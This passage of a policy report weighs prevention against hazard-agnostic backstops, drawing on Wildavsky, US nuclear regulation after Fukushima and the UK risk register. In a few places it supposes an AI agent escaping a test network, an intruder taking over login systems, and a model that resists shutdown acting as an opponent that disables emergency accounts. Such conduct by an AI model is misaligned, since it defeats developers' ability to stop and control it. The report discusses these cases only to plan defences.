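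Wildavsky argued that possible harms are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that tries to guard against every possible harm uses up the resources it would need to respond to the one it missed. It also concentrates responsibility for safety in large organisations, whose uniform response is likely to be late and wrong. Surprises may become rarer, but each is more likely to be a catastrophe. In his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but held that learning from error is usually the better strategy.

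*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, summarises his view that anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, Wildavsky preferred more resilience, because preventive measures might then do more harm than good and would sacrifice the benefits of the technology.

Stolen passwords meet both conditions, since everyone expects them and a second login step stops most of the damage. People tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers is just as predictable, but it fails the second condition. Dung and Mai cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report's finding that no method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. An agent that escapes from a test network by a route nobody thought of fails the first condition.

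Short thought that Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky reasoned that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, so new technologies must do more good than harm. Short replied that many of these hazards are old ones only recently discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments set up in anticipation of trouble. A backstop's response team likewise depends on someone having decided beforehand what to monitor. Short also doubted that companies could be trusted to run honest trials against their short-term interests, and he objected that the people harmed by an error are often not those who benefit from the experiment.

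Wildavsky himself opposed relying on resilience alone, which he said would overload the capacity to respond. His 1979 letter proposed covering the most likely or most dangerous evils in advance and dealing with the rest as they came. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) said that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

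### Prevention and a backstop at equal cost

Wildavsky's two conditions can be expressed in simple arithmetic. The comparison below is this report's own illustration and uses assumed figures to show how the quantities interact.

Let T be the total risk, measured as expected loss per year, and let m be the modelled share. Prevention removes a fraction e of the modelled risk, so it averts e × m × T. A backstop at the same cost removes a fraction r of all risk and averts r × T. The backstop averts more when:

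r > e × m

With e = 0.9 and r = 0.3, as in the table, the backstop averts more risk than prevention when m is below 0.3/0.9, or one third. In Wildavsky's terms, m measures how well people can predict the danger and e how well they know what to do about it. Prevention works well only if both are high, because they are multiplied together. If m is 0.9 but e is only 0.3, or the reverse, prevention averts 27% of the risk, less than the backstop's 30%.

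The total risk T cancels out, so two people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of an incident should still choose the same policy if they agree on e, r and m. They may still disagree about whether either policy is worth buying. If the response team costs $50 million a year and saves $30 billion per incident, it pays for itself only when the chance of an incident is above 1 in 600 per year. Nobody can verify a probability that small from the record, but judging whether it is above or below 1 in 600 is easier than estimating it exactly.

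The modelled share also falls as prevention succeeds. Suppose that 80 of 100 units of risk come from listed hazards. If prevention removes 72 of those 80, then 8 listed and 20 unlisted units remain, and the modelled share falls from 80% to 29%. A second round of prevention, even if equally effective, would avert 7.2 units, while a backstop would avert 30% of the remaining 28, or 8.4. A government with a good list of hazards should therefore begin with prevention, but move to a backstop sooner than it would have planned from its original list.

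Epstein describes the same pattern in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. In 1991 he was assessing the risks of the software for the space shuttle's main engines when a colleague, Herb Hecht, told him to pay special attention to code that seldom ran. Hecht found that rare conditions cause a disproportionate share of the failures in well-tested software, and that those failures are more severe, because testing has already removed the easy problems. Epstein's personal view is that this also holds for nuclear and chemical plants. He also recalls that in critical situations, people accustomed to strict procedures sometimes clashed with people who improvised, which suggests that an organisation may find it hard to be strong at both prevention and response.

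Analysts can list a hazard without understanding it. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. An earlier risk analysis had included helium leaks, but according to Sakharov's *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the flow was far greater than in the analysis's "maximum credible incident". Anyone estimating m should count only the part of a hazard that the analysis covers.

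### What reduces the value of a backstop

The value r = 0.3 is the product of three factors. Suppose the response team detects 80% of incidents, acts in time in half of those, and prevents three-quarters of the harm when it does. Then r = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3. Because the factors multiply, a team that detects few incidents prevents little of the total harm, even if it responds very well to those it detects.

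These figures apply only to incidents slow enough for people to affect the outcome. Sakharov's general condition for an active safeguard is that its total response time must be shorter than the time before the harm becomes unavoidable. The response time includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do, passing on the message, carrying out the action and waiting for it to take effect. In an AI incident, staff might take 20 minutes to confirm an alert, 15 to decide, 5 to reach an engineer and 10 to revoke the stolen credentials, and the intruder's open sessions might last another 30, for a total of 80 minutes. An intruder who needed only an hour to copy the data would finish before the response took full effect, even if every step worked.

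If half of all risk comes from harms that happen too fast for any response, r falls to 0.15 and the crossover falls to one sixth. Better training for the team will not help with those harms. At the collider, a proton beam circles the 27-kilometre ring in about 89 microseconds, and some failures become dangerous within one or a few turns. Engineers therefore place absorbers and collimators where they will catch a stray beam even if nobody has detected it. Comparable measures for AI include credentials that expire after a few minutes, fixed spending limits and test networks with no physical connection to the internet. These measures do not depend on knowing the cause, so they are still hazard-agnostic, but developers have to install them before the incident.

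Irreversible harm reduces r further. Restoring a server from backup undoes some damage completely, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public or bring back people who have died. If such losses cut the effect of a timely response from three-quarters to a half, r falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the crossover falls to one ninth. Irreversibility also weakens the case for waiting, since an adaptive plan is useful only if there is something left to adapt. Short raised this objection to Wildavsky, noting that damage to the biosphere might be approaching a threshold beyond which it could not recover.

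The backstop may also fail along with the safeguards it is supposed to back up. If one incident in ten also disables the response team's own systems, r drops to 0.09 and the crossover to one tenth. Sakharov gives a simplified formula for the chance that two safeguards fail together:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that a common cause disables both, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate chances of failure when there is no common cause. If two shutdown mechanisms each fail once in 100 attempts and are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If they are otherwise independent but share a login service that is down once in 200 attempts, they fail together about once in 200, roughly fifty times as often. Using different technologies helps less when they depend on the same component. The collider's monitoring systems measure different things but may all rely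 on the same equipment to dump the beam, and a developer's alarms may all ring on one duty officer's phone.

Shared weaknesses affect prevention as well. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easy to add to current models, such as training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests more on argument than experiment, and they call it exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt an e of 0.9. If shared weaknesses reduced e to 0.6 while r stayed at 0.3, the crossover would rise from a third to a half.

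### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person's choices should reflect definite probabilities, revised as evidence comes in. They object that analysts who refuse to state probabilities still use them but hide them in their choice of scenarios.

A small RDM exercise shows how this can happen. It holds e at 0.9 and combines nine modelled shares, from 10% to 90%, with five values of r, from 0.1 to 0.5. Prevention averts more in 30 of the resulting 45 futures. If the analyst leaves out modelled shares above 50% because they consider them unrealistic for AI, 25 futures remain, and the backstop averts more in 15 of them. The analyst has reversed the majority without mentioning a probability, because counting futures gives each one equal weight and dropping one gives it a weight of zero.

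Wildavsky argued in a 1979 letter that any risk assessment already combines probabilities with a ranking of how awful the outcomes would be, so someone who completes one and then says "Let's be conservative" is only preserving the policy they preferred beforehand. The same objection applies to maxmin expected utility when nobody can explain why the most pessimistic estimate should determine the choice.

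Dominitz and Manski reply that stating a probability without a credible basis is no more honest than leaving it implicit. They call this practice "incredible certitude" and cite Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This is a fair criticism of invented probabilities, but it does not justify leaving unstated the probabilities that a choice relies on.

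A better answer is to check whether the policies' ranking stays the same under different probabilities, rather than count futures. With e at 0.9 and r at 0.3, the amount that prevention averts is proportional to the modelled share, so only the average share matters. Advisers whose averages are 5%, 15% and 30% should all prefer the backstop, as should anyone else whose average is below a third. Some conclusions hold whatever probabilities one gives to listed and unlisted hazards. For example, Split is never the worst of the three policies in the table.

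Checks like this are routine in climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* calls sensitivity analysis the most common way of dealing with deep uncertainty in that field. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues also tested how stable their rankings were when they piloted capability-based planning for AI crises.

The answer works only when the ranking is stable. If one adviser puts the modelled share at 20% and another at 80%, reweighting will not settle whether Prevent or Respond is better. The Bayesian is then right that the government must either say which adviser it believes or admit that it is choosing a compromise such as Split because it cannot say.

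## What nuclear safety learned from numerical goals and portable equipment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied both approaches to the same reactors. It adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready for disasters worse than the plants were designed for.

### The 1986 safety goals

Under the goals, an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC took the background risks to be about 5 in 10,000 per year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer, so the goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

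These figures are awkward to use directly, because whether a neighbour dies depends on the wind, the evacuation and how much radioactive material escapes. Regulators and plant owners mostly use core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor's fuel would overheat badly enough to break down. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a subsidiary goal of one such event in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes such figures as "surrogate" objectives for light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that makes up the US fleet.

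NRC staff have assumed that if a core were damaged and the release were severe, a person living within ten miles would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result. Multiplying that by the surrogate limit on core damage, 1 in 10,000 per year, gives 4 in 10 million per year, a fifth of the cancer goal. The surrogate for prompt deaths is the frequency of a large early release, which has a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year.

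None of these numbers is a legal limit, so a plant with an estimate of 1 in 8,000 has not broken the law. Federal law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC has never defined as a probability. The commissioners use the goals to help decide whether existing rules are strict enough.

### How analysts calculate core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor starts with events that could disrupt it, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They get each system's chance of failure from a fault tree, which traces the failure back to pumps, valves, switches and human errors. Pumps and valves fail often enough that plants have useful records of these failures. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in an overheated core to get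 the core damage frequency.

In a simplified example, a plant loses grid power once in 30 years. Both of its emergency diesel generators fail in 1 in 500 of those outages, and in 1 in 10 of those cases nobody restores cooling in time. The core damage frequency from this sequence is 1/30 × 1/500 × 1/10, or 1 in 150,000 per year. The plant also faces a flood, once in 5,000 years, that disables the grid connection and both diesels. If the crew again fails to restore cooling one time in ten, the flood contributes 1 in 50,000 per year, three times as much as the ordinary power cuts, even though it is far rarer.

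Calculations like this changed what regulators worried about. Before the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and found that small leaks, power failures and operators' mistakes contributed more to it than large ruptures. Independent reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, operators misread the resulting leak, and about half the core melted. The study's ranking of the dangers had been a good guide even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful.

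The NRC also used risk studies to find hazards outside the original design basis. Its 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, credits such studies and operating experience with prompting the rules on station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current (AC) power, and on accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should. Plant owners now use PRA for smaller decisions too. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* explains how to use PRA to support changes to a plant's licence. For example, an owner who wants to take a pump out of service for longer can calculate how much that would raise the core damage frequency. This difference can be more reliable than the total frequency, because errors that equally affect the calculations with and without the change cancel out.

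### Counting the meltdowns

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five reactors had suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the rate in the NRC's subsidiary goal of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate had equaled that goal, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would have been only 1.6%.

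But the meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami caused all three. Counting accidents instead of reactors leaves three events. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more would be about 18%, so three would not be surprising. Defenders of the estimates add that US regulators would never have licensed Chernobyl's design, and that a US goal should be compared with the US record. That record contains one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years. A fleet that exactly met the goal would have had about a one in three chance of at least one meltdown over that period.

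Critics reply that after every accident, someone finds a reason not to count it. They also point to smaller fuel melts that the total of five leaves out, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Owners fix the cause of each accident, so the old rate may overstate today's risk, but the repairs do little about causes that have not yet appeared.

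There have been too few events for the count to settle the matter. A stronger criticism is that many published figures left out earthquakes and floods, and most PRAs analysed one reactor at a time, so they could not represent three neighbouring reactors melting down together. The estimates' modelled share was well below one, and it was low for the kind of event that struck Fukushima.

### An order defined by what the plant has lost

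The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered the automatic shutdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi; the other three were already down for maintenance. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel produces heat equal to about 6% of full power at first and roughly 0.5% after a day. The tsunami that followed exceeded 14 metres and, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), disabled most of the plant's external and internal power systems. Workers used batteries from cars to read the instruments and pumped in water with fire engines, but three cores melted.

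The plant's owner, TEPCO, had recognised tsunamis as a hazard and protected the plant against one of about 5.7 metres. A company calculation in 2008 produced a figure of 15.7 metres, but managers treated it as tentative and put off acting on it. Sand deposits inland suggest that very large tsunamis reach that coast roughly once in a thousand years, so an accurate estimate of the probability of such a wave would have been well above any ordinary threshold for attention.

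An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that US plants posed no imminent risk. It recommended that the agency keep defence in depth (several layers of protection) as its main principle, use PRA to support and adjust it, and add explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued Order EA-12-049, which told plants to prepare for losing all AC power and normal access to the ultimate heat sink (the river, lake or sea that carries away the reactor's heat) at the same time. Plants had to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool and the containment intact for as long as those losses lasted.

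The order covered natural disasters, but it specified the same plant state whichever disaster had happened. A crew could use the same pump after an earthquake, a flood or a hurricane. The approach also proved useful for other hazards. In *Draft Final Rule—Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, Victor McCree (2016), then the NRC's most senior staff official, reported that the equipment and plans partly answered a petition about solar storms, which could black out the grid for months and leave spent-fuel pools without cooling. He also proposed that the rule incorporate an older requirement for coping with explosions and fires that destroy a large part of a plant.

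FLEX, the industry's response to the order, has three phases:

- At first, the crew uses equipment already installed in the plant. Many reactors have a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, which needs no AC power but does need batteries for its controls and instruments. Operators switch off less important loads to make the batteries last longer.
- Before the batteries run down, the crew brings portable generators and pumps out of storage on the site and connects them at prepared points. A site with two reactors generally keeps three sets of the main equipment, so one can fail or be under repair.
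- Later, supplies arrive from elsewhere. The industry maintains two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to get equipment to any plant within about 24 hours. The plant can then keep going indefinitely.

The first phase limits how general the backstop is, because it relies on the plant's direct-current batteries. At Fukushima, the flood disabled batteries as well as generators. Two NRC staff members formally objected, arguing that the new rule should make plants assume the loss of both alternating-current and direct-current power. McCree replied that this would not substantially improve safety beyond existing requirements, and the requirement stayed as it was. Even a plan defined by lost function has to assume that something still works, so its designers have to judge which failures are likely.

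### Why the cost did not have to be justified

The NRC calls a new requirement on an existing plant a backfit. Under its Backfit Rule, staff must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. For the rarest accidents, that test depends heavily on the estimated frequency. Suppose equipment costs $50 million per plant, lasts 30 years and would prevent an accident costing $200 billion. Ignoring discounting, it pays for itself if it prevents more than one accident in 120,000 plant-years. An analyst would therefore buy the equipment if they estimated the preventable risk at 1 in 20,000 per plant-year, but not if they estimated it at 1 in a million.

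The NRC avoided this argument by issuing EA-12-049 as necessary for adequate protection. The Backfit Rule exempts such measures from the cost test, and a federal appeals court had held in 1987 that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. After the Fukushima accident, the commissioners judged that they could no longer consider a plant adequately protected unless it had some way to cope with a long loss of power. This judgment did not require them to claim that a similar accident was likely in the United States.

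Proposals that fell outside the adequate-protection exception were less successful. NRC staff had wanted to require plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors at once, as responders had needed to do at Fukushima. McCree reported that staff dropped the requirement after public comments because it did not qualify for the exception. A proposal for tougher instruments also failed the backfit criteria.

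The NRC turned the order into a permanent rule in 2019 and estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total. The estimate assumed that plants had already complied with the order, so it excludes the cost of FLEX itself and mostly covers checking existing arrangements against the new rule.

### The vote that put the old floods back

Portable equipment helps only if it survives whatever disabled the plant. A flood that submerges the permanent generators may also submerge a portable one stored by the river, and an earthquake can bring down the roof of the storage building or block the road to the reactor. Engineers therefore still need the hazard estimates that the order seemed to make unnecessary. They have to know how high the water could rise and how hard the ground could shake to decide where to keep the equipment and how strong to make the building.

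In the earlier example, ordinary power cuts contributed 1 in 150,000 per year to the core damage frequency and the large flood 1 in 50,000, for a total of 1 in 37,500. If portable equipment prevents core damage four times out of five in both cases, the total falls to about 1 in 187,000, a reduction of 80%. If the flood also reaches the equipment store, the equipment helps only with ordinary power cuts, and the total falls to about 1 in 47,000, a reduction of 20%.

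In 2012 the NRC asked every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. Many of the new figures exceeded what the plants were designed for. In 2019 Bloomberg journalists reviewed the plant owners' letters and counted 54 plants that were not designed for the flood risk they faced.

The 2016 draft rule would have required owners to account for the new figures in their FLEX plans, but it let them choose how. For example, an owner could work out what a particular flood would damage and plan to use everything that would still be running, without assuming the loss of all AC power. The draft therefore allowed owners to plan for these larger hazards around a specific cause, which is more precise than planning around a lost function but depends more on getting the cause right.

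On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, held that the NRC had not shown it was necessary at every plant, either for adequate protection or under the cost test. They preferred to address the new hazards site by site, using information owners had already submitted. Most owners had by then checked their FLEX plans against the new figures, so the majority saw little reason for a general rule.

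Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran argued that plants would now have to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier, when scientists knew much less about floods and earthquakes. He and Burns thought the change discarded the central lesson of Fukushima, where the plant had prepared for a smaller tsunami than the one that hit it. NRC staff had also argued, in McCree's paper, that the requirement was part of the 2012 order and so did not need a new backfit justification.

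The final rule requires "reasonable protection" for FLEX equipment against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design. A plant must therefore prepare for disasters beyond its design basis with equipment it has to protect only up to that basis. The majority's site-by-site approach can still correct this where the gap is dangerous, but only if the NRC notices the gap and acts. The dissenters have the better engineering argument, because the equipment matters most in floods that exceed the old estimate. The majority did have a reasonable legal point that a general requirement needs a general justification.

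### What the equipment is worth in a calculation

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that often criticises the NRC, has objected that owners can buy FLEX equipment of ordinary commercial quality. Permanent safety systems must meet much stricter standards for manufacture and testing. The industry answers that a spare set compensates for lower quality, and that cheap, common equipment is easier to replace. A spare set compensates for random breakdowns, but not for a flood that reaches both sets or a batch of bad fuel used in both.

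Protections that a plant has on paper can also be missing or defective in practice. In March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving a generator component weighing about 500 tons when the lifting frame collapsed. The collapse killed one worker, cut one reactor off from the grid and broke a water main. The emergency diesels started, but water got into a building through openings that were supposed to be sealed. NRC inspectors later identified more than a hundred defects in the site's flood barriers. With defects like these, planners could have had an accurate flood estimate and still been wrong about what would stay dry.

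To give FLEX credit in a PRA, analysts add branches to the event tree. They need the chance that the generator starts, the chance that it keeps running, and the chance that people decide to use it, move it and connect it before the batteries die. Plant owners have pooled their test records to estimate the first two, and portable machines have failed more often than comparable permanent ones. The human part is harder to estimate, because a drill on a clear day is weak evidence of how a crew would perform at night with debris on the roads. For illustration, if the generator starts and runs 95% of the time and the crew connects it in time 85% of the time, the strategy works about 81% of the time. With values like these, better training would raise the success rate more than a better engine would.

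In August 2020, extreme winds in Iowa cut all grid power to the Duane Arnold plant for about a day. The emergency diesels ran, and the crew did not need the portable equipment. NRC analysts later estimated that an event like this had about an 8 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage, counting FLEX among the remaining defences. Crediting portable equipment in this way includes its benefit in the risk estimate. But an owner who has earned credit for a portable generator may use it to justify relaxing another requirement, such as how quickly workers must repair a permanent one. The weaker requirement then offsets the benefit of the backstop, and the calculated risk stays the same.

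### The 2026 proposal for fixed cut-offs

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in a package of reforms released on 1 July 2026. The package would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to the regulations, and an accompanying draft guide, DG-1454, gives numerical thresholds for them.

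The guide sorts events by the frequency of whatever starts them, such as a pipe break or an earthquake. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, set out the cut-offs in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | What the applicant must do |
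|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis | Show by traditional conservative analysis that safety-grade systems can cope |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis | Use realistic assumptions, count ordinary equipment that would still work, and check for sudden jumps in damage |
| Below 1 in a million | Not credible | Nothing, unless another regulation covers the event |

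Applicants must use the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, not the best estimate. This is a safeguard because poorly understood events have wide bounds, so they tend to fall into a stricter category. An event with a best estimate of 1 in 3 million would still count as credible if the upper bound were 1 in 500,000.

A "data-backed" bound can rest on little direct data when an event is very rare. By the rule of three, analysts who relied on counting alone would need three million reactor-years without an event to place the event's frequency below 1 in a million per reactor-year. The world has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. For most events near that cut-off, the frequency has to come from a model, and the confidence bound leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

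The NRC chose to classify initiating events rather than whole accident sequences because estimating sequence frequencies would usually require a full risk assessment, which the older licensing rules do not demand. By contrast, Part 53, a newer, voluntary licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026, makes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Applicants using Part 53 also propose their own comprehensive risk metrics. The simpler method in DG-1454 saves work, but it can treat events separately when their frequencies should be counted together. A hundred events, each with a frequency just under 1 in a million per year, would together start an accident almost once in 10,000 years, and the guide would allow an applicant to leave them all out.

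ACRS called the overall approach viable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, since frequency is only one dimension of risk. It also questioned the guide's claim that compliance with the existing regulations inherently provides adequate defence in depth. The claim holds for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote those regulations, but new designs use unfamiliar coolants and safety systems and have little operating experience. The committee warned that making such broad changes so quickly could produce contradictions.

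The new definitions would be mandatory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect, though existing owners could adopt them. Station blackout and other events that have their own regulations would be treated as they are now, but the NRC acknowledges that some other events could be classed as non-credible and no longer considered. FLEX would remain because a specific rule requires it, however low the calculated frequency of a long loss of power. Combining numerical thresholds with fixed requirements is useful because a fixed requirement can keep a backstop in place even when the frequency estimate would exclude the event it covers.

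A related change would let owners modify a plant without prior approval if, among other conditions, the calculated core damage frequency rose by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year and the total stayed below 1 in 10,000. Nobody could observe an increase that small, so the safeguard depends entirely on the quality of the PRA and of the people who check it. The NRC has been losing such people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling a congressional hearing in May that the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

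The threshold rule is not yet final. The formal proposal appeared on 16 July 2026 and comments closed on 31 August. In its August 2026 slides on the proposal, the NRC estimated that the final version would come in December 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commissioners would review it around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Other rules under the same presidential order have come first, including one on licensing hearings that the NRC published on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

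### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this experience transfers well to AI. A developer can define an emergency by what it has lost, such as the ability to stop its agents or to trust its own login system, and prepare for that loss whatever the cause. But an intruder could also disable the developer's backups, just as a flood can ruin portable equipment kept in a shed by the river. This could happen if the tools for revoking credentials are behind a login service that the intruder could take over. Separate emergency accounts and a paper phone list would be safer, like equipment stored on high ground. The developer still has to estimate how far an intruder could get to decide which backups are out of reach, just as a plant has to estimate how high a flood could rise to decide where to store its equipment.

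The use of PRA to find weak points should transfer too, at least for ordinary components such as access controls and network equipment, which fail often enough for people to collect data. PRA's estimate of total risk is harder to transfer, because AI has no equivalent of the physics that nuclear engineers rely on. Those engineers can calculate how much heat a shut-down core will produce tomorrow and how many litres of water per minute will remove it, and the requirement falls with time. AI developers have no equation for how much containment an escaped agent needs, and the requirement may grow as the agent finds new machines and credentials.

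Reactors also stay in one place, and the United States has fewer than sixty nuclear power sites, so two depots can serve them all and each site can have fittings ready for the equipment. A developer's own data centres are fairly similar, and the developer can install and test a network cut-off at each one. But customers run models in thousands of other places, and once somebody has copied a model's weights, there is no site to send equipment to.

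Multiplying the frequency of a flood by the failure rate of a pump makes sense because the time and place of a flood don't depend on where the pumps are stored or whether they work. Attackers can choose both, and nuclear regulators deal with them under separate security rules. Those rules specify the kind of attack a plant must be able to defeat, without giving it an annual probability. The NRC proposed replacing many of the rules in June 2026, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the change would let owners dramatically weaken their defences.

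Analysts can treat attacks on a reactor as a special case and still learn a great deal by studying its other risks. For AI, deliberate misuse is among the main concerns, and a model that resisted shutdown would also be an opponent. An opponent who knows about a developer's emergency accounts can try to disable them first. Security exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers and tries to defeat a plant's defences, are therefore probably a better model for testing an AI backstop than the annual test of a diesel generator.

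## What pandemics and national risk registers show about general preparedness

A nuclear plant's owner prepares one site for a few kinds of loss, while a national government has to prepare for floods, epidemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks with one shared staff and budget. Many governments keep a risk register to help them decide what to prepare for. The UK's is unusually well documented because a public inquiry examined it in detail after Covid-19.

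### How the UK ranks its risks

The UK Cabinet Office compiles a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), each risk belongs to a lead department, which estimates its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years. Panels of outside experts review the estimates. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version they find plausible, so that they have something specific to score. They then place the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. In the 2023 register, the likelihood scale had five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

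*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes a 2018 briefing that shows where such figures come from. Officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3% in any year because there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century. That comes to about 14% over five years. The death toll was based on the assumptions that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which would mean about 837,500 deaths in a country of 67 million.

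### The likelihood floor

Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year, as well as emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon. Hallett found slightly different rules. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, which is equivalent to 1 in 100,000 per year. In 2019, the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, or between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The annual cut-off that Mengesha and colleagues report is therefore about right. Officials used the two years as the period for estimating likelihood, not as a separate test, but a hazard that could not occur until the third year would still have been excluded. The Cabinet Office's 2026 description of the method mentions no cut-off.

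A risk register that requires a minimum likelihood can exclude a hazard with a higher expected death toll than one it includes. Suppose a disaster that would kill ten million people has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening in the next two years, so the expected number of deaths is 50. An accident with a 1 in 4 chance of killing 100 people has an expected toll of only 25, but the register would include the accident and leave out the disaster. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, told the Inquiry that concentrating on likelihood was a mistake, because a very unlikely event with a huge impact still has that impact if it happens.

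For novel risks, the short horizon is probably a bigger problem than the floor. A technology might have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the next two years, while few people use it, and a 1 in 500 chance in each of the eight years after that. The risk over the decade would be about 1.6%, but the risk over two years would be only 2 in a million, so officials applying the 2019 rule would leave it out, even if preparing for it took five years. Before 2019 the government kept a separate assessment that looked 20 years ahead, but officials then merged the two assessments. In 2025 the government published a Chronic Risks Analysis of medium-term and long-term threats, which focuses more on trends that gradually weaken the country than on sudden emergencies.

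Officials also need an estimate of a novel risk before they can compare it with the floor, and no record is long enough to provide one for a risk this small. Whether to include the risk in the assessment is therefore a matter of judgement. In its 2025 resilience plan, the UK Government says it plans for every risk in the assessment through a lead department, so a risk left out may have nobody responsible for planning for it.

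### An influenza plan and a coronavirus

The likelihood floor did not keep Covid-19 off the register. Officials had included new infectious diseases, but only in a small outbreak. The 2019 assessment had these two scenarios:

| | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| People ill or injured | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Countermeasures assumed | None | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

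By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times as many as in the scenario for a new disease. That toll was a little over a quarter of the influenza figure, but this comparison is less meaningful because the deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines.

The figure of 200 came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in the UK. An expert committee had advised the health department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department needed numbers for its scenario, so it based them on the last outbreak. Hallett calls this a significant error because it implied that no disease other than influenza would spread widely enough to cause a pandemic. After SARS and a related virus, MERS, a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable,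 and she rejects the claim by several witnesses and departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan".

The last row of the table shows another problem. Officials assumed that contact tracing would stop a small outbreak and that nothing would stop a large one, so they never had to work out how to trace the contacts of thousands of infected people a day, or how many laboratories and staff this would take. The 2011 national pandemic strategy aimed to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. When ministers heard that the UK was "well prepared", this meant that the country should be able to manage deaths on that scale, not that it could prevent them.

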